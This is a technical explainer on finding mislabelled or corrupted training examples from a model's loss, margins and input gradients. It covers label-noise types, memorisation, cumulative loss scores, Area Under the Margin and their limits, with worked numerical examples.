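# Detecting mislabelled or corrupted training examples from a model's loss and input gradients, and the limits of this approach

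## What counts as a mislabelled, corrupted or hard training example?

Label error detection is the search for wrong labels in the data used to train machine learning models. In supervised learning, a program receives a large set of examples, each with an input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of a customer database) and a label, which is the answer for that input. Training adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. Nearly every large dataset contains some wrong labels, and checking all of them by hand costs too much, so researchers look for signs of a wrong label in the trained model's behaviour. Two such signs are the loss, which is the model's error on the example, and the input gradient, which measures how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in the input. Both signs also appear on examples that are correct but unusual, which causes most of the method's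 difficulties.

### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of grayscale images of two by two pixels, so four numbers each, and the classes cat, chicken and dog. The model combines an image's pixel values with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to get one raw output per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 2 for cat, 0 for chicken and 1 for dog, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

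Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. For the same image and model, the loss is 0.41 if the label is "cat", 1.41 if it is "dog" and 2.41 if it is "chicken". The loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

During training, a computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change form the parameter gradient, which often has millions of entries in a modern network. The input gradient is calculated similarly, but with the weights fixed and the pixel values varied. It has one entry per input value, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. A large entry means that a slight change to that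 value would change the loss a lot.

Both gradients of the loss are computed from the gap between the model's probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the image above, the gap is (−0.33, 0.09, 0.24) if the label is "cat" and (0.67, −0.91, 0.24) if it is "chicken". *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the parameter gradient therefore has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the label. The input gradient has the same factor, by the same algebra. Some detectors use a slightly different input gradient. *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) differentiates one class's logit, rather than the loss, with respect to each pixel, so its gradient lacks this factor.

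### One image of each

A mislabelled example is one whose given label differs from the label that careful, informed annotators would agree on. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes and the most widely used test of image classifiers, contains a picture of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 validation images and describe this label as an obvious error in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Another error they found took expert knowledge to identify. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is actually a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to a non-expert, and the annotators could confirm the error only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

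A corrupted example has a damaged, irrelevant or altered input, whether or not its label is right. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) gives a pixelated image as a mild case and a picture of a dog in a dataset of digits as an extreme one.

A hard example has a correct label, but the model learns it late because it is rare, ambiguous or unlike the others of its class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a picture of an airplane taken from the pilot's seat, with the runway ahead and only part of the nose in view. An automatic detector had flagged the label as a likely error, but human reviewers decided it was right. The distinction matters because hard and corrupted examples call for opposite treatments. As Seedat and colleagues point out, someone cleaning a dataset may well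 want to delete a picture of a dog from a set of digits, but may need to collect more pictures like the one from the cockpit.

An image that every model misclassifies may be mislabelled rather than hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this on ImageNet's validation images, which the models had not trained on. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison failed on 1,892 of them. Among those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything that was there.

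### Patterns of label noise

Label noise is the process that produces wrong labels. Researchers describe it by the probability that an example of one class receives the label of another. A noise transition matrix is a table of these probabilities, with one entry for each pair of true class and assigned label.

Symmetric noise makes every wrong class equally likely. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, each of the nine wrong classes receives about 4.4% of a class's examples. In asymmetric noise, the wrong label depends on the true class, so cars are mislabelled as trucks but seldom as dogs. Experimenters usually simulate this by relabelling some examples of each class as one fixed, similar class, though Seedat and colleagues use the term for any pattern of class-to-class probabilities. Instance-dependent noise also depends on the input, so a car in thick fog is more likely to be labelled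 a truck than a car in daylight is. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) explains that ambiguous or degraded inputs are mislabelled more often.

Symmetric noise is popular in experiments partly because it is easy to code, but people do not mislabel examples uniformly at random. CIFAR-100N consists of human labels for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 40.2% of those labels are wrong. Li and colleagues report that 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the true class. Each group holds five classes, so random errors would stay within the group only about 4% of the time. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also treats instance-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors.

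Sometimes an example's true class is not among the available labels. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) calls this open-set noise and lists it among the common types of noise. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Relabelling cannot fix these images because none of the classes is correct.

### Where wrong labels come from

Label errors depend on where the labels come from. In fraud detection and cyber security, a proper label requires slow work by scarce experts, so the experts often write labelling rules that a computer applies to the whole dataset. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, as well as crowd labelling and web scraping. A faulty rule can repeat the same mistake on every input it matches. Crowd workers differ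 in how well they follow the guidelines, and a few may be malicious. Web scraping takes the label from the page or the search engine. According to Volkov and colleagues, ImageNet's labels typically came from the query that retrieved the image, and often do not match the most prominent object in it. In Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled from the web, 18.4% of the labels are wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adds measurement error, deliberate corruption and the outputs of large language models to the list of sources.

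Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on how people look for errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets, from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. They put the rate for ImageNet at just under 6%, while Volkov and colleagues later put it at about 12%. Part of the difference must come from the method, since Northcutt's team had people check only the 5,440 ImageNet images that an algorithm had flagged, while Volkov's team re-annotated every image. Full re-annotations can also disagree with each other. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

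### When an input admits several labels

Some of that disagreement comes from the images rather than the annotators. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's validation images show objects of more than one class, and a photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone on it has no single right label. Northcutt and colleagues found the same problem among their 2,916 ImageNet errors. Reviewers agreed on a different correct label for 1,428 of them, about half. They accepted both the given label and the algorithm's suggestion for 597, accepted neither for 293, and reached no majority for 598.

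In language tasks, the ambiguity can be what the labels are meant to capture. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as carelessness or misread instructions, and treats other disagreement as genuine variation between people. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated answers from language models. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error alone.

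To cover ambiguous inputs, George and colleagues count a label as wrong if its true probability given the input, P(Y = y | X = x), is below a chosen threshold τ. When each input has exactly one right answer, this reduces to the ordinary meaning of "wrong". In their example, an input belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%. A label naming the rarer class is wrong if τ is 5% and acceptable if τ is 0.5%, and the data don't determine which threshold to use. George and colleagues also warn that the definition may not suit fairness work well, because the rarer answers may be the ones that matter there.

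The true probability is normally unknown, but for some datasets many votes per image give a rough estimate. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human votes for each test image of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Guo counts a CIFAR-10 test label as wrong when the most common vote is for another class. If a label gets 20 votes and another class gets 30, the label is wrong under this rule but not under a threshold of 10%. Two reasonable definitions can therefore classify the same example differently.

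Most datasets have one label per input, and the only other evidence about an example is the labels of similar examples. George and colleagues distinguish four situations by how many similar examples there are and whether their labels agree.

| | Neighbours share one class | Neighbours belong to two classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Many similar examples** | A label from another class is wrong. | Neither label counts as wrong. |
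| **Few similar examples** | The shared class is probably right, but the evidence is thin. | The example may lie near a boundary between classes, in a truly mixed region, or have a wrong label. |

Detection works best in the top left cell. In the bottom right cell, we cannot tell a rare, useful example from a mistake using the data alone. Feldman (2019) makes this point in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for an example that is the only one of its kind in the training data. From one sample, we cannot tell whether it comes from a small but real subgroup or from one so rare that learning it brings no benefit.

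### Memorisation

A network can still learn the label of such an isolated example, right or wrong, by memorising it. Feldman gave this word a formal meaning, which compares training with the example and training without it:

mem(i) = P(the model predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, after training on all the data) − P(the model predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, after training without example i)

Here xᵢ is the input and yᵢ its given label, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 95 of 100 models trained with the example predict its label, and 10 of 100 trained without it do, the memorisation value is 0.85. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because models can learn its label from the other cat pictures. A model can therefore fit a label, meaning predict it after training, without having memorised it.

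Computing this value directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimated it from 2,000 ImageNet models, each trained on a random 70% of the data, by comparing the models trained on a given example with those that were not. About 32% of the training examples had a value of 0.3 or more. The examples with high values were a mix of mislabelled images, outliers and atypical but valid images, so a high value does not prove an error. Memorising the valid ones can improve accuracy on rare cases.

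### Scores, flags and how to grade them

A detector gives each training example a score, such as its loss, and uses the scores to rank the examples by how suspicious they are. It flags an example if the score crosses a threshold. Practitioners often choose this threshold using a clean validation set, which contains held-out examples whose labels they trust.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose two mislabelled examples have losses of 2.4 and 0.9, and three correct ones have losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.4. The mislabelled example has the higher loss in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. Google's course page *ROC and AUC* notes that the measure does not depend on any threshold.

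Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and that a detector flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only about 15% because it also raises 495 false alarms. When errors are rare, even a detector with an excellent AUROC can have low precision. In real datasets, recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Northcutt and colleagues could report that 51% of their flagged candidates were wrong, on average across datasets, but nobody had checked the unflagged examples.

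## Why do wrong labels raise the loss, and how is that turned into a score?

A wrong label raises an example's loss for only part of training, because a large network can eventually fit almost any label. Networks usually fit the correct labels first, which researchers call early learning, so the loss on mislabelled examples tends to stay high for longer. Some scores detect this delay using the loss at one early moment, while others add up the loss, or a related quantity, over the whole of training.

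### Why the network fits correct labels first

Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 similar pictures of birds. Sixty are labelled "bird", and the other 40 have wrong labels spread evenly over the remaining nine classes, or about 4.4 pictures per class. Before training, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the loss on every picture is about −ln 0.1, or 2.30, whether its label is right or wrong. Each picture changes the weights according to the gap between the probabilities and the label, which is −0.9 for the labelled class and 0.1 for each other class.

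Because the pictures look alike, they affect much the same weights, and their gaps add up. The total gap for the class "bird" is 60 × (−0.9) + 40 × 0.1 = −50. For "dog" and each of the other eight classes, it is 4.4 × (−0.9) + 95.6 × 0.1 = 5.6. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its total gap, so it raises the bird logit and lowers the other nine for all 100 pictures, including the mislabelled ones.

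The loss now falls for the correctly labelled pictures and rises above 2.30 for most of the mislabelled ones. If the network could use only what the pictures have in common, this would continue until the probability of "bird" reached 0.6. At that point the two groups balance, since 60 × (−0.4) + 40 × 0.6 = 0. Each of the other classes would have a probability of about 0.044. The loss would be 0.51 for a correctly labelled picture and 3.11 for a mislabelled one.

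To lower the loss further, the network has to use details that tell individual pictures apart, such as an odd background in one photograph. The mislabelled pictures now have larger gaps between prediction and label, so they have more influence on the weights. But the network must learn them almost one by one, because a bird labelled "dog" doesn't help it learn a bird labelled "truck". With enough weights and training time, it fits them all, and the difference in loss between mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures disappears.

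Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, put this reasoning on a formal footing. They write the parameter gradient of the cross-entropy as

∇L(Θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇Nᵢ(Θ) (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Here Θ stands for the weights, n is the number of examples, ∇Nᵢ(Θ) is the derivative of example i's logits with respect to the weights, and pᵢ − yᵢ is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the label.

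Liu and colleagues then proved that early learning occurs even in a linear classifier with two classes. In their setting, the inputs form two clusters in a high-dimensional space, and a random label replaces the true one with a fixed probability. At first the gradient points mainly along the line between the cluster centres, which is the direction that separates the classes, so the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes of even the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile the gaps between prediction and label shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones, until the mislabelled ones dominate the gradient. The classifier eventually memorises every wrong label, because the space has enough other directions to fit them. Early learning therefore doesn't require a deep network or anything special about images.

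### Early learning in experiments

The experimental evidence came before the proof. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

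Arpit and colleagues also trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for one epoch (a single pass through the training data). With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random data, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. This would be expected if easy examples are those that share patterns with many others. In another experiment, they replaced inputs with random noise. Enlarging the dataset lengthened training far more when it contained noise, presumably because an extra real picture partly repeats what the network has already learned. This supports the idea that networks learn examples without patterns one by one.

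Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class of many mislabelled images, but by the end it predicted their wrong labels.

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) measured how well each example's update agreed with the general direction of training, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which 40% of the human labels are wrong. At the start, agreement was near zero for almost all examples and slightly negative for the mislabelled ones. Agreement for the mislabelled examples became more negative until about epoch 50, when they were furthest from the correctly labelled ones. This was close to the best time to stop training. Their agreement then moved back towards zero as the network fitted the wrong labels.

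Networks do not always fit correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by 113. In the first epochs, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones, and the difference was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Modular addition is an unusual task because neighbouring inputs such as 5 + 7 and 5 + 8 have different answers, and so share less than two pictures of birds do, but Liu and Lu saw the same order on MNIST. They used full-batch training in both cases, where every update uses the whole dataset, and suggest that this can give each mislabelled example a larger effect. Most image classifiers train on small random batches instead, and they commonly learn correct labels first, but a practitioner with an unusual training procedure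 should check for this before relying on the loss.

### The loss at one early epoch

The simplest score is each example's loss at a single epoch early in training. It relies on what *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis, that examples whose loss stays small very probably have correct labels. Many methods for training on noisy labels use this idea. In co-teaching, for instance, two networks train side by side, and each learns from the examples on which the other has a small loss. Liu and colleagues point out that examples chosen this way tend to be easy, so they produce small gradients, which slows learning. They also note that these examples may not cover enough of the variety in the data.

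The epoch at which to measure the loss also has to be chosen. In the bird example, the loss is the same for every picture at the start of training and low for every picture at the end. The epoch with the best accuracy on held-out data seems a sensible choice, since Arpit and colleagues found that this peak came before the networks fitted the noise.

This choice can fail for large modern networks. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting all the random labels. For a network like that, the epoch with the best held-out accuracy is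 too late for detection, because the network already predicts the wrong labels.

### A worked example

The table gives invented losses for three training examples over five epochs.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| **Hard but correct** | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| **Mislabelled** | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.98 |

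After the fifth epoch, the network gives each of the three labels a probability above 0.8, and the final losses are almost equal. They are still in the right order, but the difference of 0.1 between the hard and the mislabelled example could easily be due to chance. The average losses are much further apart. The loss on the mislabelled example also rises in the second epoch, when the network is learning the true class, which matches the explanation above. The loss on the hard example falls slowly from the start.

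The loss at a single epoch can separate mislabelled examples from hard ones better than the average over epochs. In epoch 3, the mislabelled example's loss exceeds the hard example's by 1.7, whereas their averages differ by only 0.96. But the best epoch varies with the dataset, the network and the training settings, and finding it requires some examples whose labels are known to be right or wrong. Averaging removes the need to choose an epoch, though it separates the examples less than the best epoch would.

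### Cumulative Sample Loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, call the summed loss Cumulative Sample Loss, or CSL:

CSL(i) = Σₜ ℓ(wₜ, i)

The sum runs over all training steps t, and ℓ(wₜ, i) is the loss on example i with the weights at step t. Dividing by the number of steps gives the average loss, which ranks the examples the same way. Ravikumar and colleagues chose a sum because a network may learn an example in one epoch and forget it in the next, so the time at which the loss first drops below some level is a poor guide to difficulty.

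They also relate the score to Feldman's memorisation value, which compares models trained with and without an example. Their proof goes through the input gradient, and for cross-entropy it ends with

average memorisation ≤ average CSL + β − ξ

where β limits how much removing one example can change the loss, and ξ is an offset that brings CSL into the right range. The averages are over groups of examples, so the result says little about any particular one. It is also only an upper limit. A group with a low CSL cannot contain much memorisation, but a group with a high CSL might.

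In practice, CSL tracks memorisation fairly closely. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with Feldman and Zhang's estimates of memorisation was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for the final loss. On ImageNet the correlations were 0.64 and 0.50. This is good evidence for using the loss over the whole of training, but a score that tracks memorisation will also rank some atypical but valid images highly.

To test detection, Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a random wrong class, and trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs. They compared CSL with five other scores:

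- Learning time is the first epoch at which the network predicts the label.
- Label confidence is one minus the probability of the label. It ranks examples exactly as a single loss value does.
- Confident learning uses models trained on part of the data to check the labels of the rest.
- Second-split forgetting trains a network on half of the data, continues on the other half, and records how soon the network forgets each example from the first half.
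- Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends around an input, averaged over training.

The table gives the AUROC at the lowest and highest noise rates.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.520 |
| Label confidence | 0.878 | 0.653 | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| Confident learning | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
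| Second-split forgetting | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.892 | 0.866 |
| Curvature | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| CSL | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |

CSL came first at every noise rate on both datasets, though its lead over curvature was small, and negligible on CIFAR-100 with 10% noise. Its main advantage over curvature is that it needs much less computation. If a forward pass through the network takes F operations, the backward pass that computes the gradient takes about 2F, so ordinary training takes 3F per example per epoch. The curvature score, with the ten repetitions used for these results, adds another 40F, which brings the total to about 14 times that of training alone. Second-split forgetting roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and confident learning needed three models. CSL adds almost nothing, because training already computes the losses and a program only has to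 keep a running total for each example.

The near-random result for learning time is puzzling. If networks fit wrong labels late, the first prediction that matches a wrong label should also come late, and the AUROC should be well above 0.5. Erratic training explains why this score would be worse than a sum, but it is harder to see why it would be near random.

At a noise rate of 1%, only 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 have a changed label, so even an AUROC of 0.99 can still mean many false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.989, an average of about 540 images with unchanged labels rank above each mislabelled one. A few mislabelled images ranked very low may account for much of this average, so the top of the list could still be mostly mislabelled images, but the AUROC alone doesn't show whether it is. Some of the 540 may also have been mislabelled in the original dataset. When Ravikumar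 and colleagues applied CSL to the unmodified CIFAR-100, the highest-scoring images included duplicates with conflicting labels, such as "crab" and "spider".

All of these tests used symmetric noise at low rates, which favours any loss-based score because random wrong labels have no pattern that a network could learn.

### Area Under the Margin

An older score uses the logits instead of the loss. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from the case of a bird labelled "dog". The picture's own updates raise its dog logit, while updates from correctly labelled birds raise its bird logit. The margin shows which effect is winning. It is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest of the other logits:

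M(x, y) = z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k

For an image with logits of 2 for cat, 0 for chicken and 1 for dog, the margin is 1 if the label is "cat", −1 if it is "dog" and −2 if it is "chicken". The Area Under the Margin (AUM) is the average margin over the training epochs. A low or negative AUM suggests that the label may be wrong.

Pleiss and colleagues plotted the logits of CIFAR-10 images during training with 40% of the labels wrong. For easy dog pictures, the dog logit was far above the others. For hard dog pictures, its lead was smaller, so the AUM was lower but still positive. For birds labelled "dog", the bird logit was higher than the dog logit for most of training, which made the AUM strongly negative. The margin at any single epoch was much less reliable than the AUM. The margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart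 after the first few epochs.

The margin and the loss usually agree, but the margin also depends on how probability is spread over the other classes. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the label's probability to that of the most probable other class. If a model gives the label a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the remaining 0.5 falls on a single class or is spread evenly over nine. The margin is 0 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. An example therefore looks more suspect under AUM when the remaining probability is concentrated on one class, as it often is when the label is wrong.

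CSL and the margin score also behave differently once the model has fitted a label. The loss then stays close to zero, so further epochs add little to any example's CSL. The margin can keep growing, and large positive values late in training can offset earlier negative ones. Pleiss and colleagues avoid this by stopping before the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of each training step), after which networks tend to fit their remaining examples.

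In tests with symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, AUM usually had better precision and recall than its competitors. Both were at least 90% when the noise rate was high. The hardest settings were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with few wrong labels. The ranking depended little on the network architecture, with a rank correlation of 98% between architectures. However, two of the competitors used the loss from the last of 150 epochs, so AUM's lead over them could come from using margins, averaging over training, or both.

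Wrong labels are harder to detect with either score when the noise is asymmetric. Suppose that all 40 mislabelled birds in the earlier example had the label "dog". From the shared features, the network would then predict "bird" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4. The loss on a correctly labelled bird would still be 0.51, but the loss on a mislabelled one would fall from 3.11 to 0.92. The margins would shrink from 2.6 and −2.6 to 0.4 and −0.4. In Pleiss and colleagues' experiments, AUM still worked well when 20% of labels were wrong in this way, but it missed many errors at 30% and 40%.

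### How much averaging helps

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a score based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. They count the entropy as positive if the model's top class matches the label and as negative if it doesn't, then sum it over 150 epochs. They compared this sum with the signed entropy at a single point, either halfway through training or at the end, which separates the effect of summing from the choice of quantity. The datasets contained images of skin lesions, retinas and prostate tissue, with wrong labels that imitated a classifier's typical confusions.

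The sum performed best in all 15 combinations of dataset and noise rate. With 20% of the skin lesion labels wrong, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59%, compared with 48% for the midpoint and 45% for the final epoch. Since nothing else differed between these versions, the gain must come from summing over training.

Li, Zheng and colleagues also tested AUM against two methods that fit statistical distributions to the losses. AUM was better on all three medical datasets at every noise rate. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, the F1 score was 81% for the entropy score, 75% for AUM and 64% for each of the loss-based methods. Li, Zheng and colleagues did not test CSL, and Ravikumar and colleagues did not test AUM, so neither study shows which of the two is better. At present, the case for using the whole of training is much stronger than the case for any particular quantity.

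Averaging discards the shape of the loss curve, so a loss that stays moderate and one that jumps up and down can have the same average. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) instead extracts features from each example's full sequence of losses and uses them to sort the examples into two clusters. It relies on the observation that the loss on mislabelled images may stay high or fluctuate, while the loss on correctly labelled images tends to fall steadily.

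### Averaged loss on video annotations

Video datasets can have a label for every frame, which makes checking by hand very slow. *Loss Knows Best* (Alwis, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) applies the averaged loss to this problem, but computes it on videos that were not used for training. It saves a copy of the model after each of 200 training epochs and averages each frame's loss over all the copies. The model could not memorise these frames' labels because it never trained on them. The score therefore measures how consistently the model's predictions disagree with a label across training, rather than how long the model takes to fit that label.

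Cholec80, one of their datasets, contains 80 videos of gallbladder operations, divided into seven surgical phases. The researchers gave wrong phase labels to stretches of ten test videos. In ten others, they swapped two neighbouring phases, so that each frame still matched its label but the order of events was wrong. The averaged loss detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.92 and the swapped phases with 0.785. Using only the final copy's loss gave 0.818 and 0.446, respectively.

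The second dataset, EgoPER, contains head-mounted camera footage of people preparing food and drinks. The averaged loss did much worse on this dataset than on the first, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on the five tasks, but it still beat the earlier error-detection methods on four of them. The final loss scored between 0.40 and 0.49, which is worse than guessing. Alwis and colleagues suggest that models late in training may overfit or become too confident for their loss to reveal subtle errors.

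The result depended heavily on the model. A network that processed each frame separately found wrong labels on Cholec80 even better, with an AUROC of 0.984, but it was no better than chance at finding swapped phases, because those are visible only in the sequence. On EgoPER, keeping the image-recognition part of the model fixed instead of adapting it to the videos lowered the AUROC below 0.5 on every task. If a model has not learned the task, its loss is high for reasons unrelated to the labels.

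Wrong labels in 20% of the training videos did less damage, lowering the AUROC for wrong labels only from 0.92 to 0.904. But the method needs many saved copies of the model. Using only every tenth copy reduced the AUROC to 0.857 for wrong labels and to 0.523 for swapped phases. Checking a whole dataset also requires training several models, so that every video is held out from at least one.

Alwis and colleagues warn that a high score "does not prove that an annotation is incorrect". Rare surgical phases, ambiguous images, unusual ways of doing a task and videos unlike the training set can also keep the loss high. They therefore use the score to decide which frames a person should look at first.

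## What does the gradient with respect to the input add to the loss?

The loss on an example depends only on the probability the model gives to its label. The input gradient also depends on how steeply the model's outputs change around the example. A steep change may mean that the model has fitted the label by treating that input differently from its neighbours. The gradient adds this information in deep networks, though not in the simplest models, but so far it has improved the detection of wrong labels only slightly.

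### From the loss to the input gradient

Cross-entropy depends on the input only through the logits, so the chain rule gives the input gradient in two steps. The first step is the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which *Memory Dial* (2026), a paper on memorisation in language models, gives as

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1[k = y]

Here zₖ and pₖ are the logit and the probability of class k, y is the label, and 1[k = y] equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This is the gap between prediction and label again. The second step multiplies each gap by the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the input, and adds up the results:

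∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − 1[k = y]) ∇ₓzₖ

If the image with logits of 2 for cat, 0 for chicken and 1 for dog is labelled "chicken", its input gradient is 0.67 times the gradient of the cat logit, minus 0.91 times that of the chicken logit, plus 0.24 times that of the dog logit. A different label would change only these multipliers, because the logit gradients depend only on the image and the weights.

In a linear model, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values, so its gradient is simply the list of those weights, and is the same for every image. With two classes, the gaps are −(1 − p) for the labelled class and 1 − p for the other one, where p is the probability of the label. The length, or norm, of the input gradient is therefore

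‖∇ₓL‖ = (1 − p) ‖w‖

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. The table compares it with the loss for three values of p.

| Probability of the label | Loss | Norm of the input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 ‖w‖ |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 ‖w‖ |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 ‖w‖ |

The loss and the gradient norm both rise as p falls, and ‖w‖ is the same for every example, so they rank the examples identically and have the same AUROC. They differ only in how they space the examples. As p falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss doubles, while the gradient norm grows by a tenth.

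The spacing matters once a score sums values over several epochs. Suppose the model gives one example's label a probability of 0.10 at two consecutive epochs, and another example's label 0.001 and then 0.95. The second example has the higher total loss, 6.96 against 4.61. But if ‖w‖ stays fixed, its squared gradients sum to only 1.00 ‖w‖², against 1.62 ‖w‖² for the first. Compared with summed loss, a summed gradient depends more on how long the model gets an example wrong and less on how badly.

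With more than two classes, the ranking can change even at a single epoch. If all the remaining probability falls on one class k, the norm is (1 − p) times the distance between the weights of class k and those of the labelled class. If the model uses similar weights for cars and trucks, a car labelled "truck" may have a smaller input gradient than a car labelled "dog" with the same loss. This is a disadvantage of using the gradient, since people confuse similar classes most often.

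### What a nonlinear network adds

In a nonlinear network, the logit gradients differ from one input to the next. With two classes, the norm of the input gradient is 1 − p times the slope of the margin, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label and the margin is the label's logit minus the other logit. The loss already determines p, so the norm adds information about the slope.

Suppose a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", and its nearest neighbours, at a distance d, are correctly labelled "bird". The network has fitted all these labels with a margin of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Between the mislabelled picture and a neighbour, the dog logit minus the bird logit falls from 3 to −3, so it must have a slope of at least 6/d in magnitude somewhere along the way. The wrong label therefore makes the function steep, and closer neighbours make it steeper. If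 the neighbours had the same label as the picture, the slope could be zero throughout.

The steepest part may lie between the pictures, however. The mislabelled picture may be at the top of a bump, where the slope is zero and the input gradient with it. The second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is still large there. If the bump is a parabola that falls from 3 to −3 over the distance d, the second derivative of the loss at the top is

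(1 − p) × 12/d²

The second derivative is about 2.3 for d = 0.5 and 0.14 for d = 2. It still contains the factor 1 − p, so it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If further training doubles the height of the bump, so that the margins are 6 and −6, then 1 − p falls from 0.047 to 0.0025 and the second derivative for d = 0.5 falls from 2.3 to 0.24.

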